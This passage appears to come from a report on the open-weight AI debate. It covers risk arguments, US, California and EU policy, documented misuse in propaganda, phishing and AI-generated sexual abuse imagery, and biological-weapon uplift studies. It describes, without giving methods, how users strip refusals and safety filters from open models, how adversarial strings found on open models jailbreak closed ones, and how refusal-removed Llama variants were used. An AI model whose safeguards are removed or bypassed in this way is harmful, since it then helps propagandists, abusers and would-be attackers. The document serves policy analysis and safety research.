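2. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.
3. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model to be more dangerous.
4. Publishing such a model is likely to help attackers more than defenders.
5. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as giving vetted researchers access.

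Seger and colleagues argue that developers should not publish models above some level of dangerous capability, at least until society can better withstand their misuse. They want governments to enforce this where the stakes are high enough.

Advocates of restriction had strong evidence that users could remove or bypass safeguards. A user could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Researchers had also used the open models Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Using a published model was also inexpensive. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word request cost at most 6 cents.

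Whether openness favours attackers is less certain. With ordinary software it often favours defenders, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, and a developer can fix a flaw completely and send everyone the update. Seger and colleagues argue that fixes work less well for AI. Researchers often cannot find the cause of a model's dangerous behaviour, so their fixes are partial, and someone who wants a dangerous ability has good reason to refuse an update that removes it. They call this conclusion tentative, partly because the balance between attackers and defenders varies by use. The balance also depends on how easily attackers could get the same help without the release, and open models have usually matched closed ones within months.

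The premise about mass harm had the least support. Seger and colleagues write that openness had brought clear net benefits so far and that existing models had arguably not crossed the critical threshold. They consider it prudent to assume that the next generation could, though in a footnote they decline to predict how risky it will be. They give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm, but they propose no test for which models could cause it, so a developer could accept the whole argument and still publish its next model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* later used a more definite threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, which was whether a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

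Public advocates used simpler comparisons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared openly releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops, Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says in call to ban open-source models*. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor long associated with free access to code and culture, also rejected the analogy between open models and open software, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. Like Seger and colleagues, he worried about future models and thought existing ones were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

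Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, made a more careful comparison in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He asks whether it would be right to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggests that anyone who would say no should think twice about publishing the most powerful AI. But the US National Institutes of Health does publish the genome of smallpox. Turning a sequence into a live virus takes materials and laboratory skill that are much harder to obtain than the sequence. Bengio could reply that an AI model might supply some of the missing skill, which a sequence cannot. Settling the point would require measuring how much the model adds.

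This case for restriction differs from the one OpenAI made in 2019 in several ways.

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Capability threshold in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure |
| Models affected | One existing model | Future models above some level of capability |
| Reason to wait | Time to study the model and discuss publication | Time to build defences and better safeguards |
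| Who decides | The developer | The developer, with governments enforcing rules if necessary |

The change in expected harm also changed the kind of evidence people could gather. OpenAI could release a slightly larger GPT-2, look for misuse and continue if it found none, because society could recover from some extra spam. Testing a model's usefulness for biological weapons that way would be too dangerous, so supporters of a threshold had to rely on forecasts and laboratory tests, which left more room for disagreement.

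### What does an open model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that most warnings lacked a comparison. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what already exists:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how and with what resources.
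2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing, showing that an open model can write a convincing email covers only part of the first step. Criminals already write such emails by hand, and email providers block many of them, whether a person or a model wrote them. A full assessment would estimate how many more people would fall victim if criminals had the model, and determine whether better filters could offset the increase.

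Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not establish on its own that open models have increased the risk.

The framework can also weigh against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could fine-tune an image generator on a particular person and run it on a laptop. They judged the added risk to be low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws first. They stated that this second judgement assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them,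 and that improvements in the models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

Some authors had an interest in the outcome, including Pineau, who had pressed Meta to open Llama 2, and staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The framework can still be judged on its merits, and its authors acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

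Researchers disagreed less about the technology than the public argument suggested. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that developers cannot recall published weights and struggle to monitor their use, and that users can remove safeguards. Elizabeth Seger, Rishi Bommasani and Bengio later worked together on Casper and colleagues' paper, which makes the same points.

Seger and colleagues differ from Kapoor and colleagues mainly over who has to provide evidence. Seger's group wants developers to assess the danger before a release that cannot be undone. Kapoor's group wants evidence of significant added risk before governments intervene, and warns that open developers could not comply with some proposed rules, such as liability for whatever users later do with a model. Waiting for evidence is a poor policy if the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe, but a developer can never prove that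 a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use.

### Can small additions become a large risk?

Supporters of restriction have a good answer to the marginal-risk argument, which is that small increases in risk can add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point briefly. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, and a regulator allows any release that raises the chance by less than 10%. The regulator would approve every model, but after 20 releases the attack would be about 2.65 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start (1.05²⁰).

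It is a mistake for regulators to compare each model with the one before it, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The more models developers have already published, the easier it is to justify another. Regulators can avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, or with a world that has no open models. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows such comparisons because it explicitly includes hypothetical baselines.

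A moving baseline is still right for some decisions. A developer that withholds a model prevents almost nothing if people can already download an equally capable one. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should consider together all the releases it can control. An American law in 2024 could have stopped Meta from publishing Llama, but not DeepSeek from publishing V3 in China.

Tse and colleagues describe another weakness of comparisons made on the day of release. Users may later fine-tune a model to weaken its safeguards, and better reasoning makes a model more useful for harm if people can trick it into answering. They recommend defining in advance which changes should trigger a new assessment. They also report that most evaluations in late 2026 still lacked systematic comparisons with existing tools, almost three years after Kapoor and colleagues called for them. Seger and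 colleagues had also called for shared standards on release, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to publish advanced models.

### What governments decided

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, was responsible for the report.

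The NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. It advised the government not to restrict open models for now, because the evidence did not establish that restrictions were needed. The evidence did not rule out future restrictions either, so the NTIA recommended collecting more, evaluating it regularly and being ready to act. This was close to Kapoor and colleagues' position, but it left open the possibility of a threshold later.

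California came closer to writing the threshold argument into law. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to test these models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similarly grave harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it concentrated on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

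The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts open-source models from some paperwork but not from the rules on copyright and summaries of training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

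These laws and proposals used computing power as a stand-in for danger because it is easy to measure before a model is tested. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this worked poorly for open models. Llama 3.1 405B passed the European threshold but reached only 38% of the American and Californian ones. The more capable DeepSeek-V3 fell well below all three. OpenAI had made a similar assumption in March 2024, when it proposed that only developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should have to assess catastrophic risks. The final training run for V3, released nine months later, cost only a few million dollars. Its cost was a poor measure of its ability, though V3 was not necessarily dangerous.

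President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged the development of open models. California replaced its vetoed bill with a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them from releasing dangerous models.

The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's guidelines limit the open-source exemption to models with genuinely free licences, which excludes models like Llama, whose licence restricts very large companies. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market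 access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

### Which predictions can be checked?

Hinton's comparison and Seger and colleagues' warning about what the next generation "could" do are too vague to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more precise warning at a Senate hearing in July 2023. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would be able to supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. That period ended in July 2026. The forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

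Readers can compare Ladish's warning about spam and phishing with what happened after LLaMA leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz is a critic of open releases, but in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* he predicted that Llama 3.1 405B would do no serious harm directly. He thought it might still help people develop more dangerous models. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from hacking tools depends on defenders keeping their advantage, an assumption that became testable once people could download models that were good at hacking.

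In 2024, OpenAI predicted that the abilities of the best closed models would "eventually proliferate widely." Open models have since matched GPT-4 and then GPT-5.

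## Did the fake text, spam and fake images arrive?

People now use language models for all four misuses that OpenAI listed in 2019: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others, faking social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. Most of the fake articles and posts reach few readers, and many of the people behind them use closed services such as ChatGPT. Image generators have caused more serious harm, and their open release contributed a great deal to it.

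### Misleading news articles

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the best-documented case of propagandists using a downloaded model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. The security company counted more than 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025. Most pose as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany.

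A language model fills these sites by rewriting articles from real outlets, sometimes with a pro-Russian slant. In 2024 the network published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably uses a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, that somebody has altered to remove its refusals. Dougan has spoken publicly about uncensored Llama models and complained that Western models are biased against Russian news. Some of the articles still contained the model's own comments. One comment gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to Llama 3's. A fabricated report about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note that its tone was "objective and factual". Removing refusals can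 make a model worse at following instructions, so the alteration may have caused these slips.

The rewritten articles mainly make the sites look like working newspapers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network's new machine-written text had received little or no attention on social media. CopyCop's fabricated scoops, which include deepfake videos and interviews with invented whistleblowers, get more attention, and pro-Russian influencers promote them to their existing audiences. By September 2025, only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried such a story or come up on social media.

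Dougan did not need an open model to get started. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, an earlier site with ties to the same network, which began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. Moving to Llama let Dougan avoid refusals and removed the risk of a ban.

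Other propagandists still use closed services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, probably run from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline, some on mainstream African news sites, but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. Another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader facing prosecution in Argentina, and got some of its articles onto regional Argentine news sites. Both did badly on social media. The largest Facebook page that OpenAI describes from the Africa-focused operation had about 3,000 followers, and posts on the Argentine pages typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

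OpenAI has continued to find such groups. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. These reports can't show whether propagandists prefer closed models, because OpenAI sees only what people do on its own service and has no record of what someone does with Llama on a private server.

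### Faked posts on social media

The clearest sign that open models are used in this kind of work comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm that the police had used those models. It had earlier caught other Chinese users looking for open models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

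In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign achieved very little. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular image on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108.

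These failures were part of a wider pattern. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

Counting shares misses some of the harm. The Chinese operators also filed thousands of false complaints against dissidents' accounts, set up impostor accounts and harassed people's families. According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not verify all of this but thought the claims should be taken seriously. Most of these tactics depend on a large staff and police power, and a language model only makes them somewhat more convenient.

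### Does cheap text solve the propagandist's main problem?

In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that generative AI would do little to increase the influence of false news. They said the internet already held far more misinformation than people read, and that propagandists lacked audiences and trust. A model that cuts the cost of writing an article from $50 to a few cents helps little if nobody visits the site. This is often called the bottleneck argument, because distribution limits what propagandists can achieve.

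OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had generated seven tweets from a single request, and that six accounts had each posted one. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The wording differed a little between tweets, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views. OpenAI has an interest in minimising its product's role, but anyone can check the follower and view counts.

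The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments on persuasion. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns and imitations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's imitations.

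In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a written message from the same model. Training specifically for persuasion made a small open Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, but such training also tended to make models' claims less accurate. Open models are good enough to give governments a new ability, since no government could hire enough people to hold millions of private conversations.

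These experiments don't test a propagandist's main difficulty, which is attracting an audience, because the researchers paid people to read the articles or talk to the models. The results suggest that language models would most help propagandists who already have an audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, so cheap comments and translations are more useful to it than to a new Facebook page.

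Better text can also help with distribution. The editors who ran the Godsin articles gave a propagandist access to their readers, and they would probably have rejected clumsy writing. CopyCop has added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time. The bottleneck argument explains why most of these campaigns have failed so far, but future ones could still succeed, especially if they move from public posts to personal conversations.

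### Impersonation

Criminals have used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers and officials. OpenAI describes a group, very probably in Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. The group invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and set up a copy of the FBI's website for reporting internet crime. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and produce a fake New York bar membership card, but most often to translate their messages to victims and make them sound like an American lawyer's. The FBI has warned the public about this scam.

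Spies use it in similar ways. A small set of users, probably in China, asked ChatGPT to draft emails in which a consulting firm called Nimbus Hub offered well-paid work to American state officials and policy analysts. One of them also asked how to install FaceFusion, a program that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI saw no evidence that any of the recipients had replied.

Impostor scams are much older than these tools, and it is difficult to say how much the tools have added to them. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded losses of $667 million to such scams in 2019, $2.6 billion in 2022 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Most of that growth came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Many victims never report their losses, but the figures suggest that impostor scams were growing fast without language models. The most alarming recent cases rely on copied faces and voices. In 2024 an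 employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of several colleagues.

There is little direct evidence that open language models have contributed to impersonation. The models are good enough to write the messages, and CopyCop shows that people who worry about bans will switch to them. But the best-documented groups were content to use ChatGPT until OpenAI removed them.

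### Spam and phishing

A language model can do two things for a phishing campaign: write a more convincing message, and write a different one for every target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Software based on closed models searched the web for information about each of 101 volunteers and wrote them personal emails containing a link. The results were:

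| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (ordinary spam) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not detect small differences between AI and the experts, but the difference from ordinary spam is large enough to trust. Personal phishing used to be expensive because somebody had to research each victim. A model can now do that research for very little money.

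Spammers now use AI to write emails. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam the company detected in April 2025. The share was 14% for emails in which the sender impersonates an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. These emails often need just a few carefully chosen words.

Phishing counts do not show a large increase from AI. The FBI received about 324,000 complaints about phishing and related fraud in 2021 and about 193,000 in 2024. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted a record 1.62 million attacks in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Complaints depend on victims noticing the fraud, however, and a better-written email may go unnoticed for longer. The figures also predate the rise in AI-assisted intrusions in autumn 2026. Up to mid-2025,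 AI seems mostly to have replaced human spam writers without causing the large increase in spam that many people expected.

Sending the messages was already cheap, and email filters check the sender's address and the links as well as the writing. Criminals also have other costs. OpenAI describes a romance scam against Indonesian men in which a chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist at a dating agency. The scammers found targets through paid advertisements, and staff took over from the chatbot to demand larger and larger payments. The scammers may have dealt with hundreds of people at once and taken thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. AI made the staff more productive, but the operation still needed advertising, bank accounts and a workforce.

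After the LLaMA leak, Jeffrey Ladish warned about spam and phishing, and he was right about what criminals would do. It is unknown whether they use LLaMA's successors to do it, because an email usually contains no trace of the model that wrote it.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

In 2019 OpenAI itself demonstrated how to generate fake reviews by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, so that a user could choose a product category and star rating and get a matching review. In 2024 the Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services. It was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of them, about 3%. It judged nearly 14% of the reviews fake, so people apparently still wrote most of the fake ones.

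The proportion is much higher for web articles. The marketing company Graphite took 65,000 English articles from a public archive of the web and found that AI had written about half of those published since late 2024. Ahrefs, another marketing company, studied 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found that 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. The two estimates are compatible because many writers use AI for part of an article, and the companies used different thresholds for how much AI text to count.

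All such figures depend on detectors, which make mistakes in both directions. If a detector flags a share F of the texts, wrongly flags a share p of human ones and correctly flags a share d of machine ones, then:

true machine share = (F − p) / (d − p)

Graphite found that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine articles (p = 0.042, d = 0.994). When it flags 50% of articles, the true share is about 48%, so the errors make little difference. They matter much more when machine text is rare. The same detector would flag 4.2% of a collection of reviews written entirely by people, which is more than the Transparency Company's estimate. A figure of 3% is believable only if the detector almost never flags human writing.

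Detectors can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of writing. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried seven detectors on essays by people taking an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written. People can also edit text to hide their use of AI. OpenAI found that two propaganda operations had removed the long dashes ChatGPT often uses, which in one case left a garbled article on a Ghanaian news site.

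Most machine-written text is not deceptive in the sense OpenAI had in mind in 2019. A shop's AI-written description of its own shoes isn't disinformation, and a genuine customer may use AI to tidy up a review. Search results also contain relatively little machine-written text. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, although AI was by then writing about half of all new articles.

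### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 much more cautiously than its rivals released theirs. When it announced the model in April 2022, it gave access to a small group and put everyone else on a waiting list. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data and blocked requests for sexual content and realistic images of real people. In July it began admitting a million people from the list, and in late September it opened the service to everybody.

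By then users had an unrestricted alternative. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Users could easily remove its safety filter and fine-tune the model on any pictures. OpenAI's precautions still worked for DALL-E 2, but people who wanted images OpenAI prohibited no longer had a reason to use it.

The most troublesome version was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the American company Runway released that October. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the public web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in the collection (described in Hendrix 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). LAION, the nonprofit behind it, took the data offline. In an Associated Press report carried by PBS,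 David Thiel, who led the research, said that nobody should have released such a dataset openly without checking it much more rigorously. The developers of Stable Diffusion could have prevented part of the problem and still published the weights if they had filtered their training data, as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 2.

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out a month after version 1.5. Many users disliked the new version and stayed with the older one. Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but by then other people had copied it and built many other models on it.

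### Images of child sexual abuse

Several organisations have traced this material to open models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) notes earlier misuse of face-swapping tools, but calls the arrival of open image generators a significant step-change. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, written with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, reported that offenders were using models and techniques from the open-source community. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular in dark-web communities devoted to abuse.

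Open models have kept that position. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to examine such images to get them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open systems "the tool of choice" for offenders. Offenders' forums advise against hosted services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on a single forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

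This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of openness, because the offenders explain that they choose open models because nobody can monitor their use. Researchers studying propaganda and phishing usually have to guess which model somebody used and why.

The volume is harder to establish. The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and from *Generative AI (GAI)* by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC collects reports of abuse in the United States, most of them from technology companies.

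| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF: reports containing realistic AI imagery | – | 193 | 491 |
| IWF: criminal AI images and videos | – | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| IWF: videos alone | – | 13 | 3,443 |
| NCMEC: reports with a link to generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million |

Some headlines about NCMEC's total for 2025 have been misleading. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the reports, and they contained nothing the police could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, Amazon made 380,000 reports in the first half of the year after scanning data it was collecting to train its models. The scans had found copies of already known photographs, and none of the reports concerned an image made by AI. Among the remaining reports for 2025, NCMEC counts more than 7,000 about users who had generated or possessed AI abuse imagery and more than 30,000 about users who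 had tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request. In many others, NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved.

A better measure is the number of files that NCMEC's own staff identified as AI-generated, more than 158,000 between January 2023 and December 2025. Even this count misses much of what people make with open models, because companies can report what happens on their own services but don't see images generated at home until someone shares them.

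The IWF's count has a different weakness, because it depends partly on where analysts look. The total rose by about 15% in 2025, while still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,500 and videos increased more than 260 times. The IWF thinks some producers moved from images to video when several developers released open video models that year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

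AI images remain a small part of the child abuse material in circulation. Thorn put photorealistic ones at about 1% of the files in the communities it sampled up to 2024, and the IWF still described the share as relatively small in 2026. But the total is so large that this is still a lot of material, and much of it involves real children. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the child knew the offender. Other offenders make new images of people who were abused years ago. AI images also make it harder to find children who are in danger now, because investigators can't easily tell which photographs are real.

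Children are reporting more of these images themselves. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s remove sexual pictures of themselves received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

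### Sexual images of adults

Open models are also widely used against adult women. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce images of a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models the researchers could classify depicted women. Many of the models were explicitly for making sexual images. Downloads do not measure how many images people made, but the number of adapted models shows how heavily this activity depends on access to weights. The operator of a closed service can block requests for images of a real person, and users cannot adapt the model to depict that person.

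Closed services can cause the same harm if the company does not enforce such rules. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many were less extreme than those the IWF counts. Grok was free, needed no technical skill and published its pictures on a large social network, so few offenders with open models could have reached as many people as quickly.

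In January 2026, after several governments objected, X restricted the feature for everyone, which Runway could not do for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Would a longer delay for GPT-2 have helped?

The evidence supports a different verdict for each kind of misuse.

| Misuse | Did it happen, and on what scale? | Did open weights contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | Yes. Single networks publish thousands of articles a month, mostly to small audiences | Yes for CopyCop, though it could have used a closed model less conveniently |
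| Impersonation | Yes, with serious losses for some victims. AI's share of the total is unknown | Probably a little. The best-documented groups used ChatGPT |
| Faked posts | Yes, in tens of thousands, with very few shares | Probably, in the Chinese police operation |
| Spam and phishing | Yes. AI wrote about half of spam by April 2025, without a matching rise in recorded phishing | Unknown |
| Sexual images of real people and children | Yes, on a large and growing scale | Yes, strongly, although Grok shows that closed services can do similar damage |

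Withholding GPT-2 for longer would not have changed any of these outcomes. Two students had published a full-size copy by August 2019, and the model was too weak for most of the uses described here. It could not reliably rewrite a news story on request, translate a lawyer's letter or keep up a conversation with a victim. Propagandists and scammers began using language models on a large scale only when ChatGPT and its competitors made much better ones easy to use. Any delay came from the limited quality of the models, which OpenAI did more than anyone to improve.

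A longer delay could have allowed time for better detectors, but they would have had to recognise text from models that did not yet exist. The detector OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output was of little use against text from GPT-2's successors.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better example of a release where restraint could have made a difference. Its developers could have removed the abuse images and other explicit material from the training data before publishing the model. Offenders were still using it two years later, even though newer models produced better pictures. Somebody else might have released an unfiltered model soon afterwards, but training one cost several hundred thousand dollars, so few hobbyists could have done it, and in 2022 only a handful of organisations were publishing image generators of that quality.

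## Have open models made biological weapons easier to build?

Researchers can count fake news sites and abuse images, but there are almost no biological attacks to count, so they have instead tested what models know and whether people get further with a model than without one. The best models now answer written questions about virology as well as experts do. In the largest laboratory trial so far, models gave beginners at most a modest advantage.

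### The warning about Llama 2

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early experiment on open weights and biological weapons. They asked 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to play bioterrorists who openly stated their intentions. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical influenza virus, to which most people now have some immunity. The participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B. Meta's own version usually refused to help, while a version that outsiders had altered to remove its refusals nearly always tried to help.

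No participant found everything they needed, though one came close. All but one participant thought the altered version was much more helpful. Altering the model cost about $200, while training it had cost Meta several million. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would eventually give people the means to acquire such viruses, however well the developer had trained the models to refuse.

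The experiment could not show that Llama 2 was more useful than a search engine, because nobody attempted the task without a model. Gopal and colleagues had compiled their checklist of the necessary information from published sources, so a patient reader could have found the same information.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay attacking the evidence that open models help bioterrorists, objects to experiments that have no control group. It says better evidence would show that people can't easily get the information elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from building a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. Both are fair tests, and the Llama 2 experiment passed neither. Its argument about future models assumed that they would become more accurate and that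 a lack of knowledge was a serious obstacle.

### RAND's comparison with the internet

The American research institute RAND soon ran a study with the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people plan imaginary attacks over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023.

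Experts scored each plan's biological and practical feasibility separately, from 1 to 9. The overall score was the square root of the two scores multiplied together, because an attack has to be feasible in both ways. A plan that scored 9 and 1 therefore got 3 overall, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. An extra team experienced in getting around models' refusals scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of scientific papers.

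The study had so few teams that it could easily have missed a real effect, as Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh adds that a plan is very different from a working weapon. He also discusses a similar OpenAI study, which found that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild advantage in finding information. The difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a correction that made the test stricter.

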